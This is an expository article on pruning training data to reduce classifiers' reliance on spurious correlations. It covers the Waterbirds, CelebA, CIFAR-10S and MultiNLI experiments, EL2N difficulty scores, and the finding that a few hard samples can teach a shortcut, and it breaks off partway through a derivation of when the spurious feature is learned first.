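# Data pruning against spurious correlations: finding and removing the few training samples that teach a shortcut

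## What a spurious correlation is and how reliance on it is measured

Data pruning against spurious correlations repairs a classifier by deleting part of its training data and training it again. (In machine learning, "pruning" often means removing weights from a network, which is a different technique.) A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes, and it learns to do this from samples labeled with the right class. A spurious correlation occurs when something else in the samples tends to accompany the label. For example, most photographs of gulls also show water, so a model can score well on them by detecting water, but this fails for a gull in a ploughed field. The samples to delete are chosen so that the retrained model depends less on the water. Interest in data pruning comes from experiments in which a small share of the samples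 caused most of the dependence on a spurious correlation.

The core feature of an input is the part that defines its label, such as the bird in a bird photograph. A spurious feature, such as the background, accompanies the label in the training data without defining it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a spurious correlation as one in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A model may ignore even a strong spurious correlation in a dataset, so only tests on the model can show whether it relies on one. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), who to their knowledge were the first to prune data against spurious correlations, use the term in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* for the link the model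 learns, though "shortcut" is less ambiguous for that meaning.

A person has to decide which features count as core, because this depends on what the user wants and cannot be determined from the images alone. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one.

### The Waterbirds benchmark

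The standard example is a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to contain a spurious correlation, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from a collection of scenes. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. Researchers still test on this dataset, recently in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

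A group consists of all samples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups, with these training counts:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Sagawa and colleagues give the total and the size of the smallest group, and *ExMap* (2024) lists all four counts. Two widely used papers print the counts against the wrong groups. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water, and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi and colleagues, 2021) labels the row with 56 and 1,057 "Land bird". These errors matter for pruning by group because they swap the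 largest group with a much smaller one.

Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, in which the background matches the type of bird. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. Some papers call these groups bias-aligning and bias-conflicting. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms by the ratio B(y, a) = P(a | y) / P(a), which compares how common a spurious feature a is within class y with how common it is overall. A group is bias-aligning if its ratio is above 1 and bias-conflicting if it is below 1. In Waterbirds, 95.0% of waterbirds have water behind them, compared with 25.9% of all training images, so B is about 3.7 for waterbirds on water and 0.07 for waterbirds on land. The highest ratio in a dataset is its bias level, which a practitioner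 with the group labels can compute before training a model.

### What ordinary training rewards

Ordinary training follows the principle of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It searches for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training samples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Every sample has the same weight, so a group's weight in the average is proportional to its size.

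A rule that ignores the bird and answers "landbird" for land backgrounds and "waterbird" for water backgrounds is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It is wrong on all 240 images in the minority groups. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so misclassifying all of them lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 points. ERM does push the model to correct those errors, but much more weakly than it pushes the model to use the background, which reduces the loss on the other images.

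Average accuracy on the test set can also mislead. Sagawa and colleagues split each test class evenly between the two backgrounds, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each, so the background rule gets exactly half of the images right. But the "average" or "mean" accuracy usually reported for Waterbirds weights each group by its share of the training set, which raises the rule's accuracy to 95%. A model can therefore have high mean accuracy on this benchmark without having learned anything about birds.

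Worst-group accuracy (WGA) avoids this problem by measuring test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background rule has a WGA of zero. Real networks score higher, but they can still do much worse on this group than on average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM until it fitted the data, it reached 97.3% test accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Its training accuracy was perfect in every group, including the minority groups. Training accuracy therefore could not reveal the failure, because the network had fitted the few exceptions without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

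The test set is split evenly to make accuracy estimates for the rare groups more precise. With 642 waterbirds on land, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the test set had kept the 95-to-5 skew, it would have about 64 such images and the standard error would be around six points, larger than many of the differences between methods. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange an even split only because they generated the images themselves, and most real datasets don't have one.

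Baseline results also differ between papers. For plain ERM on Waterbirds, Mulchandani and Kim report a WGA of 74.8% and *ExMap* reports 76.8%, about 15 points above the 60.0% reported by Sagawa and colleagues. Training details such as learning rate, image augmentation and stopping time differ between these papers, and I would not treat a gap of that size between papers as proof of a better method.

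Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels, which they leave uncorrected, as is common practice. A few wrong labels would be a noticeable share of a training group of 56.

### Simplicity bias

The background is useful, but a network could in principle do better by using the bird alone. Networks often don't, partly because of simplicity bias, their tendency to learn simple features first and rely on them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this on synthetic data in which one feature was simpler than the others. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to make the best use of it. After training, randomizing the simplest feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance,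 while randomizing all the complex ones left it perfect. This held for fully connected, convolutional and sequential networks, even when more complex features were added.

Such experiments use artificial data because "feature" has no general definition. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines it rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. The spurious correlation in Waterbirds is weaker than in the synthetic data, since the background predicts the label only 95% of the time. A network that classifies 60% of its worst group correctly must be using some information about the bird.

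Another result from Sagawa and colleagues fits the idea that models learn the background first. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), their ERM model scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what the background rule would score. These two figures cannot prove that the model relied on backgrounds, but they are what we would expect from simplicity bias.

A feature's simplicity depends on its shape and also, according to Mulchandani and Kim, on the share of training samples that contain it, the area it covers, whether it sits in the centre, and how noisy it is. A large, uniform feature found in most of a class is easier to learn than a small, variable one found in a few samples. Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which models relied on shortcuts that were no easier to learn than the relevant features, so simplicity does not fully explain which features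 a model uses.

### Measuring reliance with more than two classes

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) doesn't record which wrong class a model predicts. This loses no information with two classes, since a misclassified waterbird is always labeled a landbird, but with fifteen classes it means WGA can't distinguish a shortcut from a class that is simply hard. For example, a model that classifies 60 of 100 dog-sled photographs correctly has 60% accuracy on that group, whatever it predicts for the other 40. If it labels 38 of those 40 "ski", the likely cause is the snow that both classes share. If the errors are spread evenly over the fourteen other classes, only about three are "ski", and the more likely explanation is too little training data or too small a model.

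Mulchandani and Kim therefore count spurious misclassifications. They take the test samples of one class that carry another class's spurious feature, and the spurious misclassification rate is the share of these that the model assigns to that other class. In the invented example, the rate is 38% in the first case and about 3% in the second. In a two-class task, the rate is 100% minus the accuracy on that group, so it adds no information. The rate still needs a baseline, because a model might confuse dog sleds and skis even without snow. The cleanest comparison is with a model whose training data lacked the spurious feature.

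### The other datasets

Four more datasets recur in the work on pruning. One is CIFAR-10S, which Mulchandani and Kim made from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They add a vertical line to some training images of one class and to every test image of another class. They draw the line by setting the middle column of pixels in the first colour channel to the maximum value. Because they add the line themselves, they can vary its strength and measure how hard each image was before adding it.

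Their CelebA task is to classify celebrity portraits as male or female when only men wear eyeglasses in the training data, so WGA is the accuracy on women with eyeglasses. A tenth of the men wear eyeglasses in their opening example, and half do in their appendix (2,500 of 5,000). Many other papers use CelebA to classify hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature, and results on one task do not transfer to the other.

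Hard ImageNet has 15 classes of photographs with strong spurious cues. The pair of interest, ski and dog sled, share snow, trees, hills and people. MultiNLI is a text dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" in the second sentence are correlated with contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues divide the 206,175 training examples into six groups, and the smallest, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521.

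Mulchandani and Kim call Waterbirds and MultiNLI identifiable settings because the spurious feature is so strong that a model's errors or learning speed reveal which samples contain it. They call the eyeglasses task and Hard ImageNet unidentifiable settings because the feature is too weak to reveal those samples, though the model still relies on it.

### The difficulty score and the origin of data pruning

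To choose samples for removal, most of this work ranks them by difficulty. The usual score is EL2N, which Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced:

EL2N(x, y) = ‖p(w, x) − y‖₂

p(w, x) is the list of class probabilities that a model with weights w outputs for input x, and y is the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The score is the length of the vector p(w, x) − y.

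In this illustration, the model outputs probabilities in the order (landbird, waterbird). For a landbird in a forest, it outputs (0.95, 0.05) and the label is (1, 0). The difference is (−0.05, 0.05), which has length √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07, so the sample is easy. For a waterbird in a forest, it outputs (0.90, 0.10) and the label is (0, 1). The difference is (0.90, −0.90), which has length 1.27, near the maximum of √2 ≈ 1.41.

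If a wave half hides a waterbird on a lake, the bird is hard to recognize, but the model can still predict the label from the background. If it outputs (0.10, 0.90), the EL2N score is 0.14, and the sample counts as easy. EL2N measures the difficulty of the whole sample, which can differ considerably from the difficulty of the core feature when the spurious feature is strong.

When the score is measured matters, because once a network has fitted its training data, nearly every sample scores near zero. Mulchandani and Kim measure the score after the first epoch on Waterbirds and Hard ImageNet, after the fifth on MultiNLI, and after the tenth on CIFAR-10S and CelebA. Paul and colleagues define the score as an expectation over training runs and average the scores from ten runs, because scores from a single network worked less well.

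*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* removed the samples with the lowest EL2N scores as redundant, to save computation rather than to address shortcuts. On CIFAR-10, this method could discard half the training set with no loss of test accuracy. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, found a software bug that forced the withdrawal of claims about a related score, GraNd, when computed before any training, but the EL2N results stand. Dharmasiri and colleagues note that work on selecting coresets, small subsets that stand in for the full training data, has also tended to treat easy samples as dispensable. Against weak shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim use the same ranking but remove the hardest samples.

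## How few samples teach a shortcut, and which ones

Most training images in Waterbirds show the bird against a matching background, so it is no surprise when a network learns to use the background. Much rarer features can also change what a network predicts. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, cite the example of a training set that contained an image of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier trained on it gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any image with a pink background. To find out how few samples are enough to cause this, they planted their own features in a known number of training samples.

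### Counting the samples

Yang and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), which have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. In each dataset they chose a target class, such as the digit zero or airplanes, and added the same pattern to a random sample of its training images. They altered from 0 to 5,000 images in the first two datasets and from 0 to 1,000 in CIFAR-10. Three of their seven patterns were small marks, three were random noise over the whole image at increasing strengths, and one resembled the digit one. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-20, a compact image network, on CIFAR-10.

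To measure what a network had learned, they compared its output on each test image with and without the pattern. Let f(x) be the probability that the network gives the target class for image x, and let x′ be the same image with the pattern added. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

f(x′) − f(x) > ε

The threshold ε is one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for all three datasets. If the pattern raises the probability of "zero" for a picture of a seven from 0.02 to 0.15, the picture counts towards the score, even though the network may still classify it as a seven. This makes the score sensitive to effects too weak to change the predicted label.

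With the strongest noise pattern, the average score over five networks was significantly higher with three altered images than with none, on all three datasets and for both target classes tested on each. In some cases a single altered image out of 60,000 was enough. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy check would miss the problem. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% regardless of the pattern or the number of altered images. Attackers who poison training data, including that of language models, exploit the same sensitivity.

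Changing the predicted labels took more samples. Yang and colleagues added the pattern to every test image outside the target class and measured accuracy. The strong noise lowered accuracy even for networks trained without it, so part of the drop did not come from a learned correlation. Accuracy began to drop further at around 10 to 100 altered training images, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set.

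These numbers depend heavily on the pattern. Yang and colleagues measured a pattern's size as the average distance between images with the pattern and the same images without it. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between a pattern's size and its average spurious score was 0.98. The strongest noise had a size of 23.2, compared with 4.3 for the largest of the small marks. Fully connected networks could learn that mark from fewer than 100 images, but the ResNets and VGG-16 (an older and much larger image network) did not learn it. The finding that one to three samples can teach a shortcut therefore applies to a pattern that changes the whole image considerably.

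Parameter count did not explain which networks were susceptible. VGG-16, with 134 million parameters, was slightly less affected than ResNet-20, with 270,000.

Noise and corner marks are artificial, so the same researchers also ran a test on NICO++, a dataset of 55,838 photographs. Each photograph is labeled with one of 60 object classes and one of six contexts, such as grass, water or dim light. They removed all training images with one context and put back a few from a single class, so that, for example, only airplanes appeared in autumn scenes. They trained a ResNet-50 on this set, starting from weights learned on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection. They then counted how many test images of other classes in that context the network misclassified as the chosen class.

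Ten images raised this count significantly in five of nine trials. For bicycles on grass, the effect became significant at twenty images. With 100 images, it was significant in every trial that used dim light or grass. Ten images are about 0.03% of the training set in this test, and autumn scenes vary far more between photographs than a planted mark does. The other four trials showed no significant effect at ten images, so networks do not learn every natural context from so few images.

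Eyeglasses in CelebA are another natural example. Mulchandani and Kim trained a gender classifier on portraits of people without eyeglasses, and it was accurate on test images of women with eyeglasses. When 10% of the men in the training set wore eyeglasses and none of the women did, accuracy on test images of women with eyeglasses fell significantly.

### A linear model of rare features

Yang and colleagues also analyzed a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its two classes, labeled −1 and +1, are equally common. The core feature is a vector −x_c for one class and x_c for the other, plus noise with variance σ_c². A fraction γ of the positive samples also contains a spurious vector x_s, and the noise in that part of the input has variance σ_s². The classifier is a linear regression that minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large weights, weighted by λ.

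They ask how much the classifier's output rises when x_s is added to an input. Solving the equations in their proof for small γ gives

rise ≈ γ · ‖x_s‖² / (2(σ_s² + λ)) · r

where r = (σ_c² + λ) / (σ_c² + λ + ‖x_c‖²)

(The paper's approximation has ‖x_s‖ in the denominator where r has ‖x_c‖, apparently a slip.) The quantity r is the average gap between the label +1 and the output from the core feature alone. A noisy core feature leaves a large gap, and the classifier uses the spurious feature to fill part of it.

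The rise is steep when the spurious feature is strong compared with its noise. One example has ‖x_c‖² = 1, σ_c² = 0.5, ‖x_s‖² = 5, σ_s² = 0.01 and no penalty. In the solution of the full equations, the output rises by 0.07 when 0.1% of the positive samples contain the spurious feature, by 0.24 at 1% and by 0.35 at 10%. The first 1% therefore accounts for about two thirds of the effect at 10%. If the core feature is less noisy, with σ_c² = 0.05, the rise at 1% is only 0.03.

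Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition at γ = 0, although the output changes continuously, with a very steep start. They explicitly make no claim that the analysis carries over to neural networks, but it matches their experiments in one respect: most of the effect comes from the first few samples.

### The same line on easy and hard images

Yang and colleagues randomly chose which images to alter, as if the samples in a class were interchangeable. Mulchandani and Kim tested that assumption. They first trained a ResNet-20 on unaltered CIFAR-10 and scored each image's difficulty in that setting, so that the score reflected only the core feature.

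They then added the vertical line of CIFAR-10S to 100 training images of one class and trained a network on the altered data for 160 epochs. One run used the 100 easiest images of the class, and another used the 100 hardest. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so the line appeared in 2% of the class and 0.2% of the whole training set. For testing, they added the line to images of a different class.

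The spurious misclassification rate was close to zero when the line was on the easiest images and close to 100% when it was on the hardest. This comparison is convincing because the two runs differ only in which 100 images have the line.

Mulchandani and Kim also varied the line's area. The largest line had almost no effect when it was on easy images, while even the smallest caused many misclassifications when it was on hard ones. Over the range they tried, the difficulty of the bird, truck or other object mattered more than how easy the line was to see.

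A line one pixel wide in one colour channel changes a typical CIFAR-10 image by a distance of roughly 3, estimated from the images' average brightness. That is within the range of the small marks that Yang and colleagues' ResNets did not learn from randomly chosen images. Choosing hard images may explain why Mulchandani and Kim got such a strong effect from so small a feature, although the two groups also trained their networks differently.

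### How the two runs develop

When the line was on easy training images, the network began to misclassify many test images with the line within the first few epochs. Its error rate on test images with the line stayed high for the first half of training, then fell to a low level in the second half. When the line was on hard training images, that error rate stayed the same or rose in the second half.

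Mulchandani and Kim interpret this as the network learning to ignore the line once it can use the core feature. But at epoch 80, halfway through training, they cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, to a tenth of its value. Networks often improve quickly after such a cut, so the timing of the recovery may depend more on the schedule than on when the network learns the core feature. The schedule does not account for the difference between the two runs, because both used the same one. If training stops early, a model may still rely on a spurious feature that further training would have made harmless.

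Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment with groups of 100 images between the easiest and the hardest. The misclassification rate rose faster than linearly, so moving the line to slightly harder images made little difference at the easy end and a large one at the hard end. They appear to plot the rate against each group's rank, not its average difficulty score. Difficulty scores often rise steeply among the hardest few groups, so some of the curvature could come from the scores. Rank is the more useful axis for pruning, because practitioners choose what percentage of the samples to remove.

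In a 2025 news release from NC State, Kim proposed that the most difficult samples can be "noisy and ambiguous", which forces a network to rely on irrelevant information. Some hard images also look like members of another class. If a blurred truck resembles a car, the line may be the most useful feature in the image for classifying it as a truck. A network that learns this would probably also classify real cars with a line as trucks. Some of the effect could therefore depend on which two classes the experimenter pairs.

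### The word "never"

Mulchandani and Kim ran a similar experiment on text. They removed every MultiNLI example that contained a negation word, which left 191,504 training examples, 57,498 of them labeled as contradictions. They scored the remaining examples by difficulty and added the word "never" to the end of 100 contradictions, again either the easiest or the hardest. These 100 examples are 0.17% of the contradictions and 0.05% of the training set. The model was BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

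They then added "never" to test examples from the other two classes, entailment and neutral, and measured accuracy on the worse of the two groups:

| "Never" in the training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| In no examples | 67.42% |
| In the 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| In the 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

Training on the hardest examples lowered accuracy by 66 points. The model then misclassified nearly every test example that contained the word, whereas guessing would get one in three right.

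The 100 easiest examples, out of 191,504, caused a loss of 12 points, which would matter to anyone deploying the model. Mulchandani and Kim conclude from their experiments that samples with simple core features do not contribute to spurious correlations, but this result shows that the conclusion does not hold in general. More accurately, the easy examples contributed about a fifth as much as the hard ones. Mulchandani and Kim report one figure for each condition and no spread across repeated runs, so the 12-point loss could be partly chance, but the 54-point gap between easy and hard examples is too large to dismiss that way.

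The baseline worst-group accuracy was 67.42%, so the model misclassified about a third of the worse group even without the planted word in its training data. Adding "never" to a sentence can change whether another sentence entails it, so some test labels may have become wrong when the word was added. "Never" also appeared many times in BERT's pretraining text, so the word was not as new to BERT as a line was to the image network. Neither problem explains the difference between the easy and hard conditions, which share the same test examples.

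The experiments of Yang and colleagues also suggest that easy samples matter. Three images picked at random from a class have about a 6% chance of including at least one of the hardest 2%. Yet three random images with the strong noise pattern raised the spurious score in all six of their combinations. A strong enough feature can evidently have some effect on at least the predicted probabilities through samples of ordinary difficulty.

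### Removing men with eyeglasses

Adding a feature to hard samples shows that they can teach a shortcut, but not whether they are the ones that do when both easy and hard samples contain the feature. To test this on CelebA, Mulchandani and Kim ranked the men with eyeglasses by difficulty, removed some of them, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy on women with eyeglasses.

Removing the hardest 10% of these men raised that accuracy significantly, but removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, did not. Overall test accuracy did not drop much in either case. This test requires knowing which men wear eyeglasses, and pruning without that knowledge raises further problems.

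Mulchandani and Kim could not score these images without the feature, as they had on CIFAR-10, because the eyeglasses were in the original photographs. They argue that the difficulty of the whole sample is a good substitute because eyeglasses look much the same on everyone, so differences in difficulty among men who wear them should come mostly from the rest of the picture. The argument is reasonable for eyeglasses but would be weaker for a feature that is obvious in some images and barely visible in others.

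The size of the removal is unclear, because the main text and the appendix disagree on whether a tenth or half of the men wear eyeglasses. The main text says that removing a tenth of the men with eyeglasses takes out 1% of the training set. In the appendix, the set has 5,000 women and 5,000 men, and half of the men wear eyeglasses, so the removal would be 250 images, or 2.5%. If only a tenth of the men wore eyeglasses, it would be 50 images, or 0.5%. Neither figure matches the 1%, which would require 1,000 men with eyeglasses. The removal was small in every case, but someone who wants to repeat the experiment cannot tell whether to remove 50 images or 250.

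The failed removal took out 97% of the men with eyeglasses, leaving 75 by the appendix's count, or 15 if there were only 500 to begin with. These few hard images were enough to keep the shortcut in place. The successful removal kept 90% of the men with eyeglasses in the training set, which still had no women with eyeglasses. Eyeglasses therefore remained a perfect sign of "male" in the data, but the classifier relied on them much less.

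The gain could have another explanation. The hardest men to classify probably include those the model tends to mistake for women, so removing them could make it more likely to predict "female" for any ambiguous face. That would raise accuracy on women with eyeglasses even if the model's use of eyeglasses had not changed. Removing the same number of hard-to-classify men without eyeglasses would show how much of the gain comes from this effect. The CIFAR-10 experiment does not have this weakness, because both runs use the same training images.

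Mulchandani and Kim report the same pattern for the naturally occurring negation words in MultiNLI. Worst-group accuracy rose when they removed the hard examples that contained these words, but not when they removed the easy ones.

### A likely mechanism

The size of the gradient offers a simple explanation for these results. In gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, each sample changes the weights in proportion to the model's remaining error on it. A sample that the model already classifies well through its core feature has almost no error left, so it does little to teach the model to use other features.

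A logistic model with two features illustrates this. It is a sketch of the idea and not a result from any of the experiments. The model predicts class 1 with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w_c x_c + w_s x_s

Here x_c and x_s are the core and spurious features, and w_c and w_s are their weights. For a sample in class 1, the loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to w_s is −(1 − p) x_s. Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction, so a sample with the spurious feature (x_s = 1) raises w_s by the learning rate times 1 − p.

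| Predicted probability of the correct class | Push on the spurious weight | Difficulty score (EL2N) | Rise in z needed to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 4.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 5.4 |

A sample whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.30 pushes the spurious weight 70 times as hard as a sample at 0.99. With two classes, the difficulty score is √2 times the push, so ranking samples by difficulty also ranks them by how strongly they teach the spurious feature. This holds only until the spurious weight has grown enough to affect the prediction.

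The last column shows why the push from hard samples can continue for so long. If the core feature of the sample at 0.30 never becomes clearer to the model, the spurious weight has to supply the entire 5.4 increase in z needed to reach 0.99. A weight that large, learned from a few hard samples, can overturn a confident and correct prediction. For example, suppose that without the spurious feature, the model would correctly classify a test sample from the other class with 99% confidence, so that z is −4.6. Adding the feature raises z to about 0.8, and the model assigns the sample to class 1 with a probability of 0.70.

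Before the model has learned the core feature, p is near 0.5 for every sample, so easy samples also push the spurious weight. This fits the brief rise in misclassifications when the line was on easy images. The push from easy samples fades as the model learns to recognize them.

The sketch only partly explains the later recovery. No training image of the second class contained the line, so the data never pushed the spurious weight back down. That weight probably remained, while the weights for the core feature grew until they outweighed it. *Complexity Matters* (2024), a study on artificial data with simple true-or-false features, supports this. In some of its settings, the spurious weights stayed large even after the model had learned the core feature confidently. Such leftover weights could also explain the 12-point drop that easy examples caused on MultiNLI.

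The same reasoning helps explain why deleting the samples and continuing training is not enough. Yang and colleagues took networks that had learned the strongest noise pattern from 3 to 100 images, removed those images and trained the networks for another 70 epochs on the remaining data. The spurious scores hardly changed. If no training image contains the pattern, the data neither strengthen nor weaken the weights that respond to it. They also tried influence functions, which estimate how a model would differ if certain samples had been absent, but these did not work either. Anyone who prunes a dataset to remove a shortcut should therefore restart training from the weights the model had before it was trained on the bad samples. *Complexity Matters* found that retraining on a more balanced dataset did reduce the spurious weights, probably because such a dataset contains samples in which the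 spurious feature appears with the other label.

Weight decay, a standard penalty, shrinks all weights during training regardless of the data, including the spurious weight. It should weaken features that few samples support more than features that many support. Yang and colleagues found that a suitable amount of weight decay lowered the spurious score with little loss of accuracy, as did adding noise to the inputs, though neither removed the effect completely. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, made little difference. Clipping usually shrinks the combined gradient of a whole batch, so if a few hard samples with large gradients teach the shortcut, they keep the same share of the update.

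Work on whole tasks is consistent with this account. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) describes tasks designed to have a spurious feature that is easier to learn than the core one. A model of fixed size relied more on the spurious feature as the task became more complex, and a larger model relied on it less at the same complexity. This result concerns the difficulty of whole tasks rather than single samples, but in both cases the model relies on the spurious feature where the core one is hard to learn.

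Networks can also learn hard samples by memorizing details specific to each image, as the network of Sagawa and colleagues presumably did with the waterbirds on land. When a hard sample has a spurious feature, the network can either use that feature or memorize the image. The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the network uses the shared line when there is one, presumably because 100 images push the same weight in the same direction, while only one image pushes the network to learn that image's peculiar details.

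### How far the results extend

Mulchandani and Kim state in their conference slides, as a general finding, that networks learn spurious correlations from a very small fraction of the samples that contain the spurious feature. Their experiments support this for three features that look nearly the same wherever they occur: a line in a fixed position, a single word or small set of words, and eyeglasses. They tested a ResNet-20, a ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by current standards. For such features and models, the evidence that hard samples matter far more than easy ones is strong, because it comes from both adding and removing the feature.

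The claim is less certain for features that vary, such as snow, hospital equipment or a style of writing. A photograph of a ski can be hard because the ski is nearly out of the frame, or because the snow that usually helps the model is missing. Only in the first case would the sample teach the model to rely on snow, but a difficulty score could rank both equally high. The NICO++ results show that networks can learn varied contexts from few images, but Yang and colleagues picked those images without regard to difficulty, so it is unclear whether the networks learned the contexts mainly from the hard ones.

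Whether a feature causes harm also depends on the model. In *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), every even digit in the training data had a white patch in the bottom left corner, and every odd digit had one in the bottom right. In the test data, the patch's position was random. A fully connected network learned to use the patch and did badly on the test, but a network that processes the image in separate pieces and then combines them did not. The paper's explanation is that a model tends to learn a spurious feature when it can extract that feature at a much earlier layer than the core one. A sample that is hard for one network may be easy for another, so ranking samples by difficulty with one model is a risky way to predict what a very different model will learn.

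Practitioners also cannot score their samples before the spurious feature is present, whereas Mulchandani and Kim scored theirs before planting the line and word. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that the feature can dominate the difficulty score if the shortcut is strong.

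## Deciding whether the hardest samples are the ones to remove

If a strong shortcut can dominate the difficulty score, the hardest samples are not always the ones a model learns the shortcut from. Removing them can weaken the shortcut in one dataset and strengthen it in another, depending on how strong the spurious feature is compared with the core feature.

A carrier is a training sample that contains the spurious feature associated with its own class, such as a man with eyeglasses or a waterbird on water. A weak spurious feature barely changes how hard a sample is to learn, so carriers are spread evenly across the difficulty ranking. The hardest tenth of the men in CelebA therefore includes about a tenth of the men with eyeglasses, and these hard carriers contribute most to the model learning the shortcut. If half of 5,000 men wear eyeglasses, deleting the hardest 500 removes about 250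 who wear them and 250 who don't, and this can be done without knowing who wears them.

A strong spurious feature changes which samples rank as hardest. Even a half-hidden waterbird counts as easy if it is on a lake, so the hardest samples are mostly minority samples. Deleting them removes the examples that contradict the shortcut and keeps the ones that teach it.

### Where carriers fall in the ranking

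Mulchandani and Kim made two versions of CIFAR-10S to show this shift. In one, the vertical line was a much stronger signal than the object, and in the other it was only slightly stronger. In both versions they added the line to randomly chosen images, so both easy and hard objects had it. When they sorted the images by difficulty and divided them into quartiles, almost all the images with the strong line fell in the easier half, while those with the weak line were spread evenly.

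Both networks relied on the line, with a spurious misclassification rate of 58.0% for the strong line and 13.76% for the weak one. A weak feature can therefore cause a network to misclassify about one test image in seven even when it has no detectable effect on the difficulty ranking.

The benchmarks show the same contrast, though less cleanly:

| Dataset | Setting | Where the carriers fall |
|---|---|---|
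| CelebA (eyeglasses) | Unidentifiable | Evenly across the quartiles |
| Hard ImageNet | Unidentifiable | Images with and without the spurious cues are scattered evenly |
| MultiNLI | Identifiable | Almost half in the easiest quartile, 15% in the hardest |
| Waterbirds | Identifiable | They make up a large majority of the easier half |

MultiNLI lies between the extremes. Deleting the hardest quarter of its examples would remove only 15% of the carriers, so the carriers' share of the remaining data would rise by about 13% (0.85 / 0.75 ≈ 1.13). If the carriers were spread evenly across difficulty levels, the deletion would remove only the hard ones and leave the carriers' overall share unchanged.

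The description of Waterbirds tells us little on its own, because carriers are 95% of its training images and would be a large majority of any part of the ranking even if difficulty were unrelated to the background. The positions of the 240 minority images in the ranking matter more. Fazla and Hashemi plotted the distribution of EL2N scores by group and found that minority images consistently scored higher, and that removing the background from an image could change its score considerably. But Dharmasiri and colleagues found that on real data, difficulty scores only partly identify minority samples.

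### A condition for learning the spurious feature first

The idea that learning speed reveals a shortcut is older than data pruning. Nam, Cha and colleagues observed in *Learning from Failure* (2020) that networks rely on a spurious feature only when it is easier to learn than the intended one, and that this reliance is most visible early in training. Fazla and Hashemi derived a condition for when this happens.

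In their model, each sample has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1. The majority samples, a share α of the data, have a = y, and the rest have a = −y. The core feature has strength βᶜ and the spurious feature has strength βˢ. The spurious feature is learned first when

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

The factor 2α − 1 is the majority share minus the minority share, α − (1 − α). Majority samples push the model towards the spurious feature and minority samples push it back, so the net effect depends only on the difference between the two shares.

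At the start of training, the model's expected output is zero, which corresponds to a probability of one half for each class. The margin of a sample is the output multiplied by its label, so it is positive when the model leans towards the right class. The expected margins begin to change at these rates:

Majority: ½[βᶜ + βˢ(2α − 1)]

Minority: ½[βᶜ − βˢ(2α − 1)]

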